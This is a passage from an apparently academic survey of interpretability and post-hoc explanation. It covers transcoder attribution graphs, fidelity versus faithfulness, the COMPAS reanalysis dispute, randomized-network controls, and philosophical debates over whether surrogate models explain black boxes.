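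The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make any set of features match. The error terms are also constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the missing amount would be different on another prompt.

The result is an attribution graph, in which features, input tokens and error terms are nodes, and arrows show how much each contributes to the next. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so an explanation traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part "dark matter". They asked Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what in the request had led to the refusal.

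Two scores measure how much of a graph is unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without involving an error node. If features account for 90 per cent of the input at each of three successive steps, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73. One of Anthropic's example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

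*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows why the stricter score is worth reporting. The researchers edited a single fact in a language model but kept the transcoder trained on the original model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only 0.06. The features no longer described that part of the model, and the error nodes accounted for what the features missed.

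#### Testing a graph by intervention

Researchers can check an attribution graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow. The graph for Haiku computing 36 + 59 contains one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The last digit became that of 9 + 9, while the path for the sum's size was mostly unaffected. Editing the question could not separate the two paths, because changing a number's last digit also changes its size. The account is incomplete, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should by the same logic have given 92, but it gave 91.

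Across many features, the influence that graphs assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The local replacement model as a whole matched the original model less closely. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about individual steps, but a long chain of steps needs to be tested separately.

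Part of the problem is that cross-layer features can skip steps. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, a prompt about capitals, single-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph omits this exchange. The graph is shorter and easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if the model performs this exchange. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* found the same fault in a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, which the usual penalty on activity could encourage.

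#### Replacing more, and replacing it better

Keeping the original's attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked that option, because the selection happened in attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a sparse substitute for attention layers, called Lorsa. The OpenMOSS group, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers these for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

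Improvements to the transcoders themselves have mostly been gradual. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a version that fixes the number per layer.

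A more serious challenge is that some of what transcoders reproduce accurately seems to make no difference to what the model does. Transcoders are trained to minimise the error in the MLP outputs, the kind of shallow loss that Harradon and colleagues had given little weight. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured both this error and the error in the predictions on several models. It compared transcoders with an alternative that kept only each MLP's most active neurons and added a simple learned correction. The alternative reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but it came closer to the original model's predictions.

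Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models they tested, these copies accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity. The copies were also more stable across training runs. Among transcoders with about 32,000 features trained from different random starting points, about 94 per cent of the neuron copies in one transcoder had a close match in another. The figure for the remaining features works out at about 9 per cent.

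Transcoders had some advantages over neurons. They had features for specific two-word phrases, which hardly any neurons represented, and one family of transcoders also had higher replacement scores. But a feature that appears in one training run and not in the next is weak evidence about the original model, even if it has a clear label and the replacement's outputs match the original's. Before relying on such a feature, an investigator should at least check that it returns when the transcoder is retrained, and that changing it in the original model has the effect the graph predicts.

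## What agreement with the black box does and does not show

People who explain a black box with a surrogate rely on three inferences, and each can fail even if everything before it is true. The first is that a surrogate that agrees with the black box on the tested inputs also agrees with it on the inputs that matter. The second is that a surrogate that agrees on those inputs produces its outputs for the same reasons. The third is that conclusions about such a surrogate also hold for the black box.

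Investigators can measure fidelity, the explanation's agreement with the black box, using queries alone. Faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the process that produced the output, is much harder to establish. Many papers call fidelity "faithfulness", which can make a high score sound like stronger evidence than it is.

### Agreement on average

Suppose a lender approves applicants with high incomes unless a fraud check flags them, and rejects everyone else. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and the check flags 2 per cent of applicants at every income level. A surrogate that approves all high earners and rejects everyone else disagrees with the lender only about flagged high earners, who make up 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, of applicants. Its fidelity is therefore 99 per cent, yet it is wrong about every flagged high earner. It can't explain why the lender rejected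 them, because it predicts that they were approved.

If half of the test inputs are flagged applications, the disagreement rises to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, and fidelity drops to 75 per cent, even though the lender and the surrogate have not changed. The earlier fidelity figure is useful to someone forecasting how many loans the lender will make, while the 75 per cent figure is closer to what someone auditing the fraud check needs.

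If an investigator tests *n* randomly chosen applicants and finds no disagreement, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement across all applicants is below about 3/*n*. Getting this limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 tests. With only 100 tests, she would have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing a flagged high earner. The limit covers only applicants chosen in the same way, so it no longer applies if fraud becomes more common.

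A larger random test would estimate the 1 per cent more precisely, but the investigator might still dismiss the disagreements as scattered errors. To find the pattern, she has to look at which applicants the two models disagree about, or think of testing flagged applicants separately. A developer can also build a system that looks harmless on the queries an investigator is likely to send.

### The same answers for different reasons

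Suppose that in a lender's records every high earner owns a home and every low earner rents. "Approve high incomes" and "approve homeowners" fit these records equally well, but only the first would approve a high-earning renter. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the available observations fit several incompatible explanations. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

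An investigator who can choose her own queries has a major advantage over one who can only study a system's past decisions. She can, for example, invent a high-earning renter and see whether the lender approves him. But queries only show which inputs affect the output, so they could not tell the network that counts the lender's three conditions from the one with three detectors.

### The dispute over COMPAS

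COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outside researchers could not query it, so they had to fit models to scores it had already produced, without many of the inputs it had used.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a study of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds of an outcome, to data on 6,172 defendants. The model used each defendant's race, sex, age, earlier offences, seriousness of charge and whether they reoffended within two years to predict whether they got a medium or high score instead of a low one. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors.

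The published coefficients give this figure for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. His estimated chance of a higher score is 17.9 per cent if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black. For an otherwise identical man with ten earlier offences, the chances are about 76 and 84 per cent, a relative increase of only 10 per cent. So even if the regression is right, "45 per cent more likely" does not apply to defendants in general.

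*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that the regression got the effect of age wrong. The COMPAS guide gave a formula that adds up weighted terms, with age and age at first arrest lowering the score and everything else raising it. Someone with no risk factors whose first arrest is the current one should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula is linear, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age, but they lay on a curve. The lowest general score fell by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

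ProPublica had divided people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Rudin, Wang and Coker wrongly said in their 2018 preprint that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, but they describe the bands correctly in the published version. On the reconstructed curve, the score drops by about 0.87 between the ages of 25 and 45, while ProPublica's regression does not distinguish by age within that range. Race and age are correlated in the Broward County data, so the regression may have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

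Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and used four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race. The most accurate kind had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. For every model that used race, another was almost as accurate without it. They concluded that once a model accounts for age and criminal history, race may have little or no further bearing on the scores.

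This is a good objection to ProPublica's inference, but it does not show that COMPAS ignores race or things closely related to it. Including race lowered the error by about 2 or 3 per cent in all eight comparisons across the general and violent scores. For the general score, the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. They expected race to act as a proxy for some of these answers, so the small improvement suggests a weak dependence on race. But none of the models predicted the remaining scores well, so the similar fit with and without race is weak evidence about COMPAS itself.

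#### The replies

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and called the regression misspecified. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, another rebuttal, concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and had not shown bias in COMPAS itself. ProPublica replied that it had looked for a relationship between race and high scores, and that black defendants tend to get higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics.

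ProPublica's claim is about COMPAS's outputs, so it could be true however COMPAS computes them. But the claim depends on which defendants count as similar, and a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old are not very similar if age matters this much. ProPublica also found, without relying on the regression, that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rudin and colleagues dispute that this shows bias, since a model using only age would look just as unfair by the same standard.

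Northpointe also replied to the reanalysis, saying that its guide gave a "clearly informal description" of the violence score, not a technical one (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that the guide had printed an equation. They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age nonlinearly, which would mean they were right about the curve.

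The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reanalysis had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from using the wrong input.

The published data are not enough to determine how much COMPAS relies on race. Someone who could query it would learn much more by changing one answer on the questionnaire at a time. Without that access, it is better to report a range for its reliance on race than an estimate from a single model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, cited by Rudin and colleagues, considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race.

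### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI have similar problems, since many of them produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail.

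| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings | LIME selects different features on a second run |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | A small decision tree approximates the parity of 20 inputs |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Income and home ownership both account for the lender's records |
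| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The quantity measured is not the one the claim is about | An investigator cites fidelity as evidence of a system's reasons |

More data and standard statistical methods can reduce estimation error, and a low score can reveal misspecification. The other two failures are harder to notice because the score may be high even when they occur.

The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a system. Researchers have to specify three things: which questions they will ask and how often, what kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure a wrong answer. The best explanation *e* minimises

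*L*(*e*) = the average over queries *q* of *d*(correct answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

where *d* measures the error. This resembles the objective for a global surrogate, but a query can also ask what would happen if someone changed the system's internals. The task is identifiable if only one acceptable explanation achieves the minimum.

A small example in the paper shows how identifiability can fail. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off either unit, the other still gives the right output every time. The explanations "the network uses *A*" and "the network uses *B*" therefore both have an error of zero. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple.

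If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only *A*, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

Using fewer queries never makes an explanation more identifiable. An explanation that answers a set of queries correctly also answers any subset of them correctly, so removing queries can increase the number of explanations that fit but never reduce it. Local surrogates restrict the queries to inputs near one chosen input, which makes high fidelity easier to achieve but can also leave more rival explanations that fit equally well.

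#### Random networks as a control

The paper's most practical proposal is to run the same method on copies of the network with randomized weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, the result is no evidence that the network learned anything in training. With *B* random copies, the p-value is

(1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

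Twenty copies are enough for a result below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with results from 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input and remains after passing through random layers.

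This test takes little effort, and more researchers should use it. A surrogate decision tree that closely matches a random network still correctly describes how that network behaves, so the match undermines only the further claim that the tree shows what training taught the network. Passing the test does not establish identifiability, because a trained network can beat every random copy and still have two equally good explanations, as with *A* and *B*.

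### Conclusions that do not carry over

A surrogate can closely match a network and still be a poor guide to how well the network does its job. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, a fidelity (R²) of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

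| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Someone who judged the network by its surrogate would conclude that it was worse than a plain linear model, when it was better. The surrogate missed 8 per cent of the variation, and the network's whole advantage over the linear model was only 9 points of R², so the surrogate may have left out most of what made the network worth using.

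The surrogate predictably did worse than the plain linear model, since ordinary regression picks the linear model that best fits the actual costs in its data. The size of the gap is more interesting. TREPAN's extracted trees, however, did better than ordinary trees. A surrogate can therefore predict better or worse than a model fitted to the data, and fidelity alone does not show which.

Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate to predict California house prices using districts in the middle 80 per cent by income, then tested them on the richest and poorest tenths as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the richest. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower among the richest, where the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. Stable fidelity showed only that the surrogate still matched the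 network about as well as before, and did not reveal that the network had become much less reliable.

Fidelity fell to 0.289 among the poorest tenth. A user who saw only the figure for the middle range would not have known that the explanation no longer applied.

Some conclusions drawn from a surrogate do hold for the original model, but investigators have to check them there. Bastani and colleagues found a fault in a diabetes model by reading a surrogate, then confirmed it in the model itself. The surrogate helped them decide where to look, and its fidelity no longer mattered once they had checked the model.

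### Measures of faithfulness

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed two measures. Suppose a system labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra".

- **Consistency** is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation is something else, such as "contains a baobab tree".

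In the lender example, the explanation "high income" for an approval has a sufficiency of 98 per cent because the lender approves 98 per cent of high earners. If fraud checks flagged half of the applicants, the sufficiency would be 50 per cent, and the same explanation of the same decision would be much less informative.

Both measures compare explanations only with predictions, so they measure fidelity, not faithfulness in the stricter sense. The network that counts conditions and the one with three detectors would get identical scores for the same explanations. A perfect score also does not guarantee an accurate fit. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its scores and base value add up to the output, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. Yet SHAP's additive fit to the phrase "not bad" was wrong by 0.45 for two of the four versions.

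Dasgupta and colleagues also worked out how many samples it takes to estimate these measures. If an explainer can give *k* different explanations, a sample of

*k* · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

inputs keeps the average squared error below ε. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves and a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), this comes to about 14 million inputs. The guarantee is very cautious. In their experiment, a tree of this size explained its own predictions, so the true value of both measures was 1, and the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 inputs. Smaller trees needed far fewer, because each explanation came up more often.

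Dasgupta and colleagues proved that if every input gets its own explanation, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer whose consistency and sufficiency are 1 from one for which both are 0.5, since the investigator never sees the same explanation twice. This is a practical problem for SHAP, whose scores have many decimal places and hardly ever repeat. On six datasets, its estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Rounding the scores to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on census data but left it at 0 on chess data.

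The best explainer also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two groups, one with most of the lower earners and the other with most of the higher earners. Of the four methods tested, Anchors was the most consistent in the first group and SHAP in the second. A hospital or bank that picks a method because of its published scores should therefore test it on data from its own patients or customers.

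*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures what an explanation loses when researchers make it easier to read. A map of how sensitive a network is to each pixel often looks grainy, so some methods smooth it, which in effect replaces the network with a smoother surrogate. The paper's "explanation gap" is the difference in the amount of fine detail between the original and smoothed maps. A large gap is a warning that the network may rely on detail that the smoothing removed. A small gap offers only limited reassurance, because two maps can contain the same amount of fine detail and still highlight different objects.

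To test faithfulness in the stricter sense, researchers need to know or change something about the model's process. With access to the internals, they can alter part of the network and check whether the explanation predicts the result, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Haiku's arithmetic. They can also plant a known flaw in a model and check whether the explanation method reveals it.

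## Whether an approximation can count as an explanation

However well a surrogate does in tests, it is still a different model from the one that made the decision. For this reason Rudin thinks people should not call it an explanation at all. Her argument is a dilemma, which runs roughly like this:

1. A surrogate either agrees with the black box on every input or disagrees with it on some.
2. If it always agrees, people can use the surrogate and throw the black box away.
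3. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the black box in those cases. A user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust it in any of them.
4. So no surrogate is a trustworthy explanation of a black box that people still need.
5. Therefore, people who make high-stakes decisions should use a model they can read in the first place.

The second premise holds for global surrogates but not for local ones. A linear model might match a bank's network perfectly for applicants who closely resemble one woman. The linear model would not apply to anyone else, so the bank would still need the network to decide their applications.

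The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a user can run both models on the same case. If the surrogate approves an applicant whom the bank rejected, the user knows to discard the explanation. But Rudin also objects that the two models may use different features even when they agree. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". In one of her examples, an image classifier's heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the photograph mattered, but not what made it count as evidence of a dog. This objection is harder to answer than the dilemma, because it can apply even to a surrogate that agrees with the black box on every case.

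### Whether a readable model is available

The last step of the argument assumes that a readable model would do the job about as well. Rudin supports this with a rival to COMPAS, the courts' risk-scoring tool. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
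- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype each of 130 factors 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

This is a strong case against COMPAS, but weaker evidence that simple models can replace complicated ones. Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The example shows that courts gain little from a secret formula, but not that a short list of rules could match a large neural network.

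Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not found such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This weaker rule seems well worth adopting, because it would show how often choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy. But neither rule helps people decide what to do when no interpretable model is as accurate as the black box.

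Large language models (LLMs) are the obvious example of black-box systems that have no readable substitute, since no readable model comes close to them at translating a document or summarising a case file. As Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

Leonelli shares Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations and proposes moving the reasoning out of the language model. In a system for deciding benefit claims, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network designed by experts would then work out whether the claimant is eligible, and a rejected claimant could challenge a particular step in the network's reasoning.

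Leonelli admits that the translation from text into the network's variables is the most uncertain part of the design. It also makes the system partly opaque again. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network may make valid inferences from the wrong income, although its consistency checks might catch some of these errors. The design suits only decisions whose logic experts can write down.

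For other tasks, people can do without the system, use it without an explanation, or use it with an approximate one. An approximate explanation is better than no explanation only if it gives the user some real understanding.

### The charge of "ersatz" understanding

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argued in 2021 that an approximation of a black-box system does not explain it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report that Babic and his colleagues called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz" understanding. On this view, a surrogate model gives reasons that could have led to the prediction, whether or not they did, and leaves the user falsely believing that she understands the system. That could be worse than having no explanation, because a doctor who knows that she doesn't understand a prediction has a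 reason to look for other evidence, and an empty explanation may take that reason away.

Nearly every surrogate computes its answers differently from the black box and sometimes gives different ones. The objection to counting surrogates as explanations rests on these two facts. Philosophers who defend surrogates accept both facts but deny that they rule out understanding.

### Idealizations in science

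Scientists often use models with the same two faults. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact, which is false of every real gas, and its predictions are only roughly right. It still helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealization.

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that surrogates such as LIME's are idealized models of black boxes. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, says the argument rests on three similarities between surrogates and other idealized models. Both are simple enough to grasp, indicate which factors make no difference, and pick out one pattern from among many. For a refused loan, LIME might give weights to income and debt and zero to everything else. The zeros are false if the bank's network uses every input. But if the local fit is good, the applicant can correctly conclude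 from them that small changes to the other factors would have mattered little.

Some idealizations even leave out factors that matter. Vampire bats share food with neighbours that failed to feed, and biologists have explained this with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how a bat that shares food can benefit in the long run.

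Another philosopher, Andrés Páez, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, he observes that idealizations and thought experiments contribute to scientific understanding although they are literally false. For Páez, the aim is understanding, so the devices that make a black box understandable need not represent it truthfully either.

These arguments show only that a surrogate's falsehoods do not automatically disqualify it as an explanation. A particular surrogate may still explain nothing, as some simple, false accounts do.

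Oh (2024) extends the comparison in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so someone who accepts one should also accept a simplification of a black box. This misses part of Rudin's point. If the three-rule list leads a court to refuse a man bail, the rules may be wrong about him, but they are exactly how the system reached its prediction. A surrogate can be wrong both about the man and about how the black box reached its prediction.

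Oh's notion of "bounded factivity" is more helpful. It requires an explanation to be true within limits stated in the explanation. But Oh concedes that nobody has yet turned the idea into measurable criteria.

### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as useful to doctors. They argue that these explanations can improve a doctor's functional understanding (knowing how a system behaves without knowing its mechanism), make doctors and AI systems more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

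Hatherley and colleagues also see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard than human experts. A doctor's account of a diagnosis, they argue, often fails to match the mental process that produced it, yet patients and other clinicians rely on such accounts.

The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban approximate explanations while trusting experts' accounts of their own reasoning. But it shows only that both kinds of explanation can be unreliable. Colleagues can also question a doctor and notice if she ignores her stated reasons the next time, but they can't question a heat map.

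The evidence on accuracy has a similar weakness. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps improved radiologists' AI-assisted detection of lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. A heat map may help simply because it directs the radiologist to a patch of the x-ray, which she then judges for herself. That would be a good reason to show her the map, even if it explained nothing about the network.

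For justification, Hatherley and colleagues want doctors to have both the surrogate and information about how the developers designed the system, which data they used, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. A doctor with all this could justify following the system's advice, but the justification would probably depend mostly on the system's record of reliability.

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution, and they do not claim that explanations solve all of it. Their objection to the thesis is their most useful point, because a surrogate may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

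### A surrogate that only has to fit the record

One way to avoid Rudin's dilemma is to claim less for the surrogate. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) borrow a standard from constructive empiricism, the philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. On this view, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it fits everything observable, not that the unobservable things it mentions exist.

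Müller and colleagues apply this to surrogates. The surrogate must agree with every recorded output of the black box, and the people who maintain it must repair it whenever a new output contradicts it. They must also document how they built and changed it. Nobody claims that the surrogate works the way the black box does, or guarantees that it will match the black box on the next input.

As a test, they built a surrogate for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes from seven measurements. The procedure has four steps:

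1. Record the network's answer for an animal, and use LIME to find up to three measurements that counted most towards it.
2. Look for a "box" defined on those measurements. A box gives a range for each one and has a single class as its label.
3. If no box contains the animal, stretch a box with the right label or make a new one.
4. If the animal falls in a box with the wrong label, dissolve the box and redistribute its animals.

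After processing 4,177 animals, the surrogate had only 20 boxes, spread over 16 sets of measurements. Just 187 of the animals, or 4.5 per cent, had required an update.

This is very compact, but the boxes depend heavily on the network. Before anyone can look up a new animal, LIME has to query the network with 5,000 altered copies, and its scores are for the answer the network has already given. The 20 boxes are divided into 16 sets, so at least 12 sets contain a single box, and in those sets LIME's choice of measurements alone determines the answer. The low rate of updates is therefore not evidence that a person could use the boxes to predict the network's answers from an animal's measurements alone.

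Müller and colleagues also set a weaker standard than van Fraassen. He requires a theory to fit everything observable, including cases nobody has looked at, while they ask only that a surrogate agree with the observations available so far. A table of past inputs and outputs would meet that requirement but explain nothing. Müller and colleagues also want the surrogate to be compact and easy to follow, but they treat these as practical virtues that make an adequate surrogate more useful, not more likely to be true.

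This matters when two surrogates fit the record equally well, as "approve high incomes" and "approve homeowners" did for the lender whose high earners all owned homes. Someone who only wants to summarise past decisions can use either, but a high-earning renter who wants to know whether he would be approved needs the right one. Müller and colleagues suggest recording other information besides the outputs, such as LIME's scores, so that fewer surrogates fit.

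### When a distortion is harmless

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but wants a way to tell a good idealization from a deceptive one. She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To simplify the calculation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption.

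Her test comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can write a more exact equation, with extra terms for the interactions between particles, and check that these terms are close to zero in those conditions. At high pressure the interactions matter, so physicists use a different equation.

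The test also gives sensible results for surrogates. The surrogate that approves all high earners omits the lender's fraud check. This omission barely matters to someone estimating how many loans the lender will make, but the check made the difference for a high earner it flagged. SHAP's scores for "not bad" fail the test because they don't show that "not" reverses "bad". KernelSHAP can have the opposite fault, giving weight to a homeowner's savings when they played no part in the decision.

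Sullivan concludes that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations (which state what change to the input would reverse a decision) are prone to such failures. A defender of Fleisher's view could reply that Sullivan's test is too strict, since the bat model distorts factors that do make a difference. Sullivan allows for other kinds of idealization, though, and uses Strevens's account as a starting point.

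The bat model is acceptable partly because the biologists who use it know that it leaves out sexual reproduction. A loan applicant who sees weights for income and debt lacks this kind of background knowledge and may never learn that a fraud check exists. Users therefore need to be told when a surrogate leaves out something that matters. Sullivan's framework lends some support to this requirement, because it covers how an idealization is presented to users as well as what it distorts.

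### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Sullivan also distinguishes how an explanation simplifies a model from how the model simplifies the world. Users can easily confuse the two. For example, a doctor who learns that a network relied on one part of an x-ray may conclude that that part shows the disease.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when the model and the explanation are as good as possible. They describe a chain,

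*f* ← *h* ← *g*,

where *f* is the real phenomenon, *h* is the model that approximates it and *g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world. They test faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its answers in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

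Their main example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest x-rays. Heat maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right on an x-ray. When researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was right about the networks but would have misled anyone who took it as information about the disease.

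Testing at more hospitals exposes a misleading feature only if its link with the disease is absent at one of them. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for an x-ray might be linked to the diagnosis everywhere researchers can look. A network that used position would then pass every such test. To expose it, researchers would need to know enough about the disease to create an unusual case, such as an image with signs of disease added and the position unchanged.

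This argument does not particularly support Rudin's remedy, because a readable decision tree could rely on the same markers. A user would find them more easily in the tree, but would still need medical knowledge to recognise that they are unrelated to the disease.

Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, and Oh's earlier paper describes an example. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. The best network relied more on nerve structures and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell than on the beta cells that make insulin. The researchers used the explanations to decide what to measure in the tissue, and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The evidence about diabetes comes from these measurements rather than from the explanations.

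### Human-sounding reasons for a game agent

Some systems produce explanations without fitting anything to the black box's behaviour. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and colleagues built one for an agent that plays Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They asked people to play the game and explain their moves aloud. They then trained a neural network to turn a game position and a move into the sort of sentence a player would say. They called this "rationalization" and did not claim that the sentences reported how the agent had decided.

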